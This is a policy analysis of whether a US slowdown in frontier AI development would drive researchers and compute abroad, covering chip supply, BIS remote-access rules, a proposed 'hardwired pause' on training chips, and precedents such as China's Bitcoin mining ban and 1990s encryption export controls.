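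A single data centre can supply enough power for 35,000 H100s, which would draw about 38 megawatts at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips. A frontier company's whole fleet of chips is much harder to replace, since OpenAI's drew 1.9 gigawatts. Construction can be quick where power is available. In 2024, xAI (now SpaceXAI) took 122 days to set up its first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis. But new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. A team could resume work within weeks if it rents existing chips, but it might wait longer than the slowdown lasts if it needs a new power supply.

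Large clusters also need engineers who can keep them running. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. At the same rate per chip, a run on 35,000 similar chips would be interrupted about every hour and a half. Engineers have to write the software that saves the run's progress and restarts it, and few people outside the frontier companies have done this on such a scale.

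### Where the chips are

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share has grown from between 60% and 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

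That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Perhaps 2.7 million of them were therefore outside the United States and China. A team that wanted 35,000 would need little more than 1% of those, while rebuilding OpenAI's 2025 fleet would take almost two thirds.

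| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) |
| Rest of the world outside the US and China | roughly 2.7 million |

The company figures are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with 90% confidence intervals. The five companies together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or some 40% of the world total. Epoch concludes that most AI compute probably goes to other users. Much of those users' compute runs smaller models and ordinary products such as search, and its owners could redirect some of it to frontier training if a customer paid enough.

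Who owns the chips matters at least as much as where they are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that ownership does not establish location, because a company can build data centres in other countries. Redwood Research says Microsoft, Amazon and Google keep almost all their AI data centres in the United States. At their foreign sites, the host government controls the land and electricity, but the American owner decides who may use the chips. A researcher who moved to Dublin and rented chips from Microsoft would still depend on a company that Congress can regulate.

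Control is also divided in the Gulf. The Emirati company G42 is building a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, that would run about 183,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of OpenAI's fleet. The chips also need American export licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. War is another risk. Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

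Europe has enough chips for a serious small project. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class, but many groups of scientists share it. In 2025, Mistral announced a data centre south of Paris with 18,000 newer, faster chips. The European Union plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. One of these might hold as many chips as OpenAI used to train Astra, but Europe would have to buy the chips from American companies.

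China has more compute than any other destination, but how much is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, both by counting chips and by working backwards from what Chinese models need. The total includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and ChinaTalk is confident in it only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's compute through 2025, which implies a total closer to two million. Public counts of Chinese AI clusters are lower, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as minimums because so much of the country's infrastructure is hidden.

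Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Neither estimate supports this for the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents. It may be true now, since OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. In any case, many Chinese companies share the country's chips, so an engineer who joined one would have much less to work with than the national total suggests.

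### How far people can make up for missing chips

Suppose 30% of a laboratory's researchers moved abroad and found 2% of its compute. A simple model of their output is

output = staff^0.4 × compute^0.6

with each quantity measured as a fraction of what the laboratory used to have. The result is 0.3^0.4 × 0.02^0.6, or about 0.06, so they would produce some 6% of the laboratory's former output. The exponents are illustrative, and nobody has measured them reliably.

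With these exponents, more chips would help the emigrants much more than more colleagues would. If the other 70% of the researchers followed them, output would rise from 6% to only 10%. If the original group instead obtained 10% of the old compute, output would rise to 16%.

A team abroad may also have no customers to serve, so it could use all its compute for research. If the old laboratory used half of its compute to run its products, 2% of the laboratory's total is 4% of what its researchers had, and the team's output would be about 9% of what it was before.

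The formula assumes that staff can partly replace compute. Researchers can avoid some experiments by thinking carefully, but they still have to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if the inputs can't replace each other at all, and it is one in the formula above. The table keeps the weights at 0.4 and 0.6 and changes only the elasticity.

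| How easily staff can replace compute | Elasticity | Output with 30% of staff and 2% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 2% |
| As in the formula above | 1 | 6% |
| Fairly easily | 2.6 | 10% |
| Perfectly | infinite | 13% |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6. A second model, in which experiments must grow along with frontier models to remain informative, gave about zero. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to decide between the two models. The second seems closer to the situation of a team trying to build a frontier model, because some problems appear only at large scale. If so, the team's output would be nearer 2% than 10%.

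Many emigrants would join an existing company instead of founding their own, and would have to share its chips. If they increased its research staff by 10% and its compute stayed the same, the formula gives about 4% more output. They could add more if they knew methods that helped the whole company use its chips more efficiently.

AI models that do research make chips even more important, because each copy of a model needs compute to run. A team with 2% of the chips can run few copies. As these models take over more of the work, losing staff may also set a laboratory back less.

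### How long the shortage would last

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and a team has a fraction s of the compute behind today's frontier models, it can match them after

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g) years

With 2% of the compute, the team has to become 50 times as efficient to catch up. It would catch up sooner if it also acquired more chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The last column below assumes that the team's compute grows at the same rate.

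| Efficiency gain per year | Years to match today's frontier with 2% of the compute | If the team's compute also grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 times | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 16 times | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Estimates of the annual gain vary even more widely than this table shows. The best-known one comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their confidence interval was five to 14 months, or about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Aaron Scher argued in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year", that small models may catch up with older, larger ones much faster. At 60 times a year, the team would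 need less than a year.

A relocated team would be trying to repeat, with less compute, what others have already done, and the higher estimates describe that kind of work. But small models catch up partly through distillation from newer, better models. A slowdown would make those models scarcer, so Scher's rate would probably not continue.

It is also unclear how much of the past gain people with few chips could have obtained. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models and could explain less than a 10-fold improvement, out of an estimated 22,000-fold total. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A team with 2% of the compute would gain less from innovations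 like these than a frontier company would.

Epoch's Anson Ho argues that companies with more compute should find improvements faster because they can run more experiments. ChinaTalk cites his argument in doubting the common suggestion that a shortage of chips forces researchers to be inventive. American companies have made far more efficiency gains than Chinese ones, though some of the Chinese gains are famous. A pause that stopped frontier experiments at home would therefore probably slow efficiency gains everywhere.

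A cap on training compute could help developers abroad, because thousands of capable people might switch to improving algorithms on small models, and anyone abroad could read what they published. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, considers an international regime that deals with this by restricting research as well as large training runs. The restrictions would cover work that makes models more capable in general and work on spreading training across distant sites. A government that wanted its cap to last would probably need similar restrictions, but these would stop many more researchers from doing their work and give them a reason to leave.

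The calculation applies to a frontier that stands still, as it would in a complete pause. If companies at home kept advancing slowly, the team would take longer to catch up. Suppose the team's effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by efficiency, grew sixfold each year while the companies' doubled. The gap would then shrink by a factor of three each year, and catching up would take 3.6 years instead of 2.2.

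### Renting chips across a border

A relocated team could also rent chips remotely, which US export law mostly did not cover until November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

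BIS changed course with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 H100s. That is 0.04% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and a company would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations with it.

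The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in a third country starts renting chips above the limit to a Chinese company, the owner needs permission for the new use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already rent them out this way have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must also check who their customers' customers are. If a data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS treats that as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve.

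A researcher who moved from San Francisco to a Chinese company would therefore find it harder to use foreign chips than a month earlier. The limit would not apply if he founded a company in London instead, because Britain is not on the list. The rule depends on where a company and its parent are based, not on the founder's nationality. It applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover foreign companies' use of chips inside the United States.

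BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this does not apply when the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the supplier reports the transaction. An American company could therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence for the chips, but a start-up founded there by American emigrants would need one.

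Congress or BIS could adapt this approach to a slowdown by restricting customers who plan to train a model that would be illegal in the United States, rather than customers who are Chinese. The rule would then cover American chips in London and Abu Dhabi, including those already installed. However, WilmerHale questions whether current law gives BIS the authority for everything in the November rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. A slowdown law could grant BIS the authority explicitly.

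### China's own chips

Chinese companies that lose access to rented American chips will depend more on Chinese-made ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

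Huawei's output could still grow while its share falls. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5 times a year, it would be about six times as large after two years. Huawei's output could then fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 1% and still be about 50% larger than it is today. A team's ability to match a frozen frontier depends on how many chips it can get. Nvidia's much larger output affects that team only if somebody uses those chips to move the frontier forward.

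A slowdown in the United States could also make American chips easier to get elsewhere. If American companies needed fewer chips for training, manufacturers would look for other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. Less than 2% of that quarter's shipments would supply the team with 35,000 H100-equivalents. Many of the spare chips would go to running existing models, and Washington could block sales of the rest to countries that hosted halted projects.

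### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed stopping production of chips that can train frontier models. Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that this "hardwired pause" might last ten years. Factories would make chips for inference, or running a finished model. Training needs additional operations to work out how each of the model's weights should change. A manufacturer can restrict those operations, and could even limit a chip to approved models.

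An extreme version of such a chip already exists. The Toronto start-up Taalas permanently etches the weights of a small Meta model into its HC1 chip, which it claims produces about 17,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per second for each user. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests of that figure. Frontier models are far larger, so the chip shows only that the idea works on a small scale.

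Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that a handful of governments could control the supply of new chips because so few companies can make advanced ones. They write that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and that ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Countries would also have to register existing chips, check that nobody was using them to train AI, and gradually retire them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think this is realistic because advancing the frontier of AI takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be very hard to hide. Meanwhile, the public could keep using the models it already has.

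The main advantage of restricting new chips to running models, as far as relocation is concerned, is that researchers and companies that moved abroad could not buy new training chips in any country. Most other plans for a pause let compute keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040 and finds that a country that secretly broke it would need less time to reach the frozen frontier with each year of the pause, because it would have more chips. At 2.5 times a year, compute would grow almost a hundredfold over those five years. If the new chips could only run models, that growth would not help anyone train them.

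But the plan needs both superpowers, and the authors study only a scenario in which each wants to pause as long as it can verify that the other is pausing. Holliday suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining it. Fithian expects that if China refused, controls on equipment could slow it down a lot, but says this would be much harder than reaching an agreement. China can already build the second-best type of lithography machine, though it still needs some foreign components.

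*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon written before the proposal, argues that treaties like this don't work. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American military protection more than the treaty with stopping others. Three of the four (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty, so its record is better evidence about countries outside an agreement than about cheating by members. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear weapons, because a country that stays outside still needs a supplier of lithography machines.

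If a model etched into silicon had a flaw, the chip's owner would have to replace it, as ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* notes, although the HC1 can load small adjustments. Less specialised inference chips would avoid this problem, but they might be easier to adapt for training. In Mint, the three authors themselves warn that companies with approved models could become monopolists, and that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips.

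They also make its length depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and on that basis ten years looks very optimistic. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take two chips after a decade. It would still need 10,000 only if efficiency improved by no more than about 26% a year. Researchers can look for better algorithms with far fewer chips than a frontier run takes, so emigrants would have useful work to do even if production of training chips stopped completely.

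## Earlier cases of regulated work moving abroad

Governments have restricted other kinds of technical work, and some of it moved abroad. Bitcoin mining is the closest case to AI training, at least in its equipment. Miners also run huge numbers of specialised chips wherever they can find cheap power.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Miners' computers compete to guess the answer to a puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new coins. The network's total computing power is its hashrate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

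In May 2021, China announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining to control financial risk (Fortune, 2021). The best evidence of where miners went comes from four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, which countries their members appeared to be in. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives each country's share of mining before the crackdown, and *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the shares just after it. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) continues the series to January 2022. The 2026 figures, from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), are estimates by Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, and may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

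| Share of world hashrate | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% (declared) | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | about 1.6% |

Mining in China stopped quickly. The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the ban, and reached its lowest point on 27 June. By 21 December it had almost returned to its earlier level. Some of that recovery came from new machines, so we can't tell how many of the old ones moved abroad. But the combined share of the United States and Kazakhstan had risen by nearly 30 percentage points by the end of August, which would be hard to explain without relocation.

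Chinese miners were used to moving their machines. Every year they took them from Xinjiang, where they used mostly coal power, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Rauchs reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% over the 2020 wet season. Miners who could move their machines this way could also ship them abroad.

The table probably exaggerates how much mining left China. Its data up to April 2021 cover only about 37% of the network, and a miner can disguise her location by routing her internet traffic through another country. Declared mining in China fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had carried on secretly behind foreign addresses, and later felt safe enough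 to use Chinese ones. The June collapse in total hashrate was real, though, since researchers can estimate the total from the public record without knowing where miners are.

Bitcoin mining in China has survived five years of the ban, mostly in small, scattered sites, some of them off the electricity grid. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's mining power at about 145 EH/s in late 2025. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumours of police raids around that time, and experts cited by ForkLog said raids in December caused a small decline. By mid-2026 the figure was 115 EH/s. That is still more than the roughly 80 EH/s that ran there legally in January 2021, though it probably takes far fewer machines because newer ones are much faster. The ban didn't cover the companies that design mining machines, and Bitmain, the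 largest, stayed in Beijing.

Miners in Kazakhstan soon faced power cuts, a week-long internet shutdown, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered mines, and by mid-2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten. The United States kept its gains. Miners there clustered in states such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, perhaps because of cheap electricity, space to install machines and favourable laws.

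Mining was already shifting to the United States before the ban, and much of the growth outside China would have happened anyway. A leakage rate calculated from these figures would therefore overstate the ban's effect. Between January 2021 and January 2022, mining in China fell by about 40 EH/s and mining elsewhere rose by about 78 EH/s, which would give a rate of nearly 200%.

Bitcoin mining also differs from AI development in that miners automatically earn more coins when others stop. The network issues roughly the same number of coins each day, however many machines are running, so if 38% of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine eventually earns about 61% more coins (1 ÷ 0.62). If an AI developer in San Francisco stops, one in Paris may win some of its customers but does not automatically make more progress.

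The case is therefore good evidence that people can move specialised computers within months, but weak evidence about research. Miners need a machine, power and an internet connection, but they don't need contact with one another, and a machine works as well in Texas as in Sichuan. The sites may matter more for AI than the machines, because mining chips can't train AI models but mines have land and large power connections. Philpot reports that publicly listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

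### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but not abroad. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the government treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions before 1996. In late 1996, it moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and let manufacturers export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted a plan to add a way of recovering the key.

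Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. But a 56-bit key was still too weak, and by 1998 a $250,000 machine could break one. Foreign companies were already selling 128-bit products and telling customers that American ones were crippled.

RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, responded by developing a product in Australia. Tech Monitor reports that RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, saw this as the only way to compete with foreign rivals, and chose Australia because its universities and companies already had encryption experts. RSA hired two of them, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a free version of the software that secures web connections. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the Commerce Department approved the plan on condition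 that RSA used no American technology or staff to make the product. RSA could then sell the product almost anywhere, including the United States.

RSA got round the rule by paying foreigners to build, in their own country, something its American staff already knew how to build. Nobody had to emigrate, and the condition discouraged it, because an American engineer who joined the Brisbane team would have undermined the arrangement.

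*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that PGP, RSA and Sun had also bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad. The paper reproduces the September 1998 findings of a government advisory committee, which reported that many American companies had formed partnerships in which a foreign supplier added the encryption to American software. Companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had gained skills and business as a result, according to the committee. Its most worrying example was Brokat, a German company that began by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software.

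Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, 22% more than a similar survey had found 17 months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the study, and the researchers may have found some of the extra products by looking harder. The advisory committee also warned that a count of foreign products does not accurately measure the effect of controls.

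According to the study, people in many countries already had expertise in encryption, so this was "not a case of the technology slipping away" from the United States. Most of the designs submitted for the next US government encryption standard came from abroad.

The government relaxed the controls in January 2000, after industry lobbying and court rulings that treated encryption code as speech. It still reviewed products before their first sale and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

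*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count 17 years later and found 865 products, of which 304 were American and 112 German. The United States was still the largest producer, and its products were the most widely used. But its share of the products counted had fallen from 59% in 1997 to 35%, and most of that period came after the controls were relaxed. The surveys used different methods, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The fall may have had more to do with the spread of computer science courses than with export law, since Schneier and colleagues note that far more people around the world now understand cryptography.

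They also describe products that can move between countries very easily. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a program that encrypts disks, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania each continued developing their own version. Algorithms for training AI could spread the same way, but the work of building a frontier model could not, because it requires far more computing power than the laptop a programmer needs to write good encryption.

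### Tests of self-driving cars and delivery drones

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco. California required a permit for testing such cars. Uber refused to apply, arguing that the rule did not cover its cars because an employee sat behind the wheel ready to take over. A week later, the state revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. The next day, Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor had publicly invited the company. By February, they were carrying passengers in Tempe.

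Uber moved only its testing to Arizona. Its engineers stayed in San Francisco and Pittsburgh, where the company had its main self-driving research centre. Uber had moved the tests rather than apply for a $150 Californian permit, but it applied for one in March 2017 and received it. In March 2018, one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended the tests, and Uber closed the Arizona operation in May. By then, dozens of other companies had obtained Californian permits, and the state remained a centre of self-driving research.

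In 2014, American companies needed special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones commercially. Amazon applied that July and began testing drones in Canada and Britain while it waited. When the FAA approved a drone in March 2015, Amazon complained that it had already stopped using that model. British regulators were more flexible, and in December 2016 Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer, near Cambridge.

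This time some research did follow the tests, because Amazon built an engineering team in Cambridge. But its main drone team stayed in Seattle, and Amazon cut much of the British operation in 2021. The company began regular deliveries in California and Texas in late 2022, after the FAA certified it as an airline.

These accounts rely on company announcements and regulators' decisions, since nobody seems to have counted all the tests that moved. In each case, the work was easy to move because a test needs only a few vehicles, a small crew and a place that allows it, and engineers elsewhere can study the data. California and the FAA also regulated only what happened on their own roads and in their own airspace. A slowdown that regulated only what happened in American data centres would likewise encourage companies to move work abroad, since researchers can use foreign data centres remotely.

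### What environmental rules have done to factories

Individual cases attract attention because work moved abroad. Economists have more systematic evidence on environmental rules. They have spent decades looking for pollution havens, countries that attract polluting industries by regulating them less.

Studies of whether environmental rules push industry abroad have found an effect, usually a small one. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most. For the average industry, these costs accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that stricter air pollution rules led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their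 foreign output by about 9%. The companies did not especially favour developing countries, which is some evidence against the theory that they were looking for the weakest rules.

The effect is small partly because pollution control is a minor cost for most industries, and partly because dirty industries tend to be hard to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs were the least mobile. A steelworks costs billions and needs a port, a power supply and customers nearby, so its owner may pay for filters rather than abandon it.

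Carbon leakage, the model for the leakage rate in AI, comes partly from business lost to foreign factories and partly from cheaper fuel abroad. The first part is easy to express. If foreign factories replace a fraction r of the output lost at home, and emit e times as much for each tonne they make, then

L = r × e

If foreign producers replace 10% of the lost steel and emit 1.4 times as much per tonne, leakage from lost business is 14%. If they replace all of it and emit 1.3 times as much per tonne, leakage is 130%, and the policy increases world emissions.

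Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage, the share of a country's emissions cuts that is offset by increases abroad. The estimates came from 25 studies, nearly all of them based on economic models. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. It averaged 6% when the regulating countries also taxed the carbon in imports. Babiker (2005) estimated leakage as high as 130% by assuming that buyers do not care where a product comes from and that factories become more efficient as they grow.

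The estimates differ because the models are based on different assumptions about how readily customers switch to foreign suppliers and how far fuel prices fall. Leakage is also higher when only a few countries act, because their factories have many competitors outside the group. For the same reason, a slowdown in AI development would push more work elsewhere if only California adopted it than if all rich democracies did.

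Studies of what happened have found less carbon leakage than models predicted, at least in Europe. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's emissions trading system caused leakage in manufacturing. But for most of the period they studied, permits were cheap, and the most exposed industries received many of them free.

That seriously limits how far these numbers apply to AI. They come from rules that raised production costs by a few per cent, which a factory owner could pay without moving, whereas a ban leaves no option to pay and continue. The average of 14% is therefore only a starting point, and it would be a poor guide to a pause even if AI companies resembled steelworks.

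An American slowdown would free chips for other buyers, which is closely analogous to the fuel-price effect. The counterpart of an import tax would be a ban on selling foreign models in the home market if they were built in breach of the limits.

### Whether a broken cluster re-forms elsewhere

Some people draw the opposite lesson from history. They argue that most innovation in any industry happens in one or a few cities, and that building such a cluster takes an unusual combination of capital, talent, law and culture, so one destroyed by regulation usually does not reappear in another country. On this view, a government can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop others from copying an existing one.

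Nuclear power is their main example. In the United States, no reactor whose construction began after 1978 produced power until 2023, largely because regulation made building so expensive. Most reactors elsewhere still use types of design that date from before 1970. Even some of China's newest experimental reactors are based on old ones. Its small molten salt reactor follows one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the 1960s, and its pebble-bed reactor a German one that started in 1967.

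The nuclear example supports the claim about invention but not the idea that work stops everywhere. France built most of its reactors after 1978, starting from an American design, and South Korea and China became major builders later. Much of that would have happened without American regulation, because these countries wanted electricity and had little oil. Cheap fossil fuels and accidents, as well as regulation, held nuclear power back.

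Bitcoin mining re-formed abroad in six months, but this does not contradict the claim, because mining was never an innovative cluster. The innovative part of the industry, machine design, stayed in China. Uber's researchers did not move with its cars. Encryption controls shifted some development to foreign companies, but they never broke up the American cluster, because American companies could keep inventing and selling at home.

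None of the three cases is therefore a proper test of the claim that research clusters rarely move. They are consistent with it mainly because none of the rules stopped the research. Supporters of the claim also chose their examples partly because progress had stopped, which makes halts in progress look more common than they are.

AI differs from most of these examples because other clusters already exist. Those in Beijing, Hangzhou and London could absorb some of San Francisco's people and ideas. If AI followed the pattern of nuclear power, a long American pause would slow the invention of new methods worldwide, but the United States would still lose its lead as foreign developers continued to copy what Americans had invented before the pause.

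### What predicts movement

The cases suggest four conditions that make regulated work easier to move. The table scores each from 0, where the condition keeps work at home, to 2, where it makes leaving easy. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several by a point.

| | Bitcoin mining | Encryption | Vehicle and drone tests | Heavy industry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
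| Portable equipment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Access to the home market from abroad | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalties that do not reach abroad | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A ready destination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| What moved | Most machines, within months | Some new development, over years | Tests, within days to months | Usually little | Unknown |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single zero can be enough to keep work from moving. Heavy industry can often sell to its old customers from abroad and doesn't have to fear punishment there, but it can't move its steelworks.

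Frontier AI scores 1 for equipment. Chips are as portable as mining machines, but miners could restart with a single machine, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips. The score would be 2 for research on small models and close to 0 for all of a company's chips.

Whether a company that relocates can still sell to its home market depends on how the law is written. Any foreign company can sell an AI model over the internet, as foreign encryption companies did with their software. A slowdown law could forbid American businesses to buy models trained in breach of its limits, which would remove most of the revenue a company could earn by relocating. Such a ban would work less well against a model whose weights anyone can download for free.

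AI differs most clearly from the earlier cases in how far penalties can reach. China did not pursue miners who went to Texas, and California had no authority over cars in Tempe. The United States can restrict a relocated company's access to chips and banks, as Redwood Research has argued. The score of 0 applies to such companies, but an engineer who took a job abroad should get at least a 1, because the government would have much less to withhold from her.

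The destination score would be 2 for Chinese citizens, but for most others it depends on whether Britain stays outside the slowdown. Kazakhstan's experience suggests that a country that starts with spare capacity can run short once many people arrive.

The conditions only describe how easily work can leave. People also need a reason to go, and a total ban gives them a stronger one than a permit or a tax. Uber could have stayed in San Francisco by buying a $150 permit, and RSA's American staff kept their jobs. Chinese Bitcoin miners, who had no legal way to continue at home, moved the most.

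The score for penalties also holds only if the government wants to use them. In RSA's case it chose not to. According to WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, the company's lawyers worked with the Commerce Department to set up the Australian subsidiary. The same department enforces chip controls today. If officials saw a slowdown as a burden on American business, they might approve foreign projects that the law allowed them to stop.

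## Controls on know-how: export law, secrecy and employment contracts

A government can let researchers emigrate and still forbid them to use or pass on what they know. The United States does this for nuclear technology and some chip-making, and Taiwan and South Korea do it for chip engineering. But American rules are much stricter about China than about allies, and an American who joined a British AI company during a slowdown probably wouldn't break any export rules.

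### Conversations that count as exports

If someone in the United States tells a foreign national about controlled technology, or shows her controlled source code, BIS treats this as an export, called a deemed export, even though nothing has left the country. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. According to CustomsMobile, the export counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an Iranian who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* adds that the rule does not apply to refugees or people with green cards.

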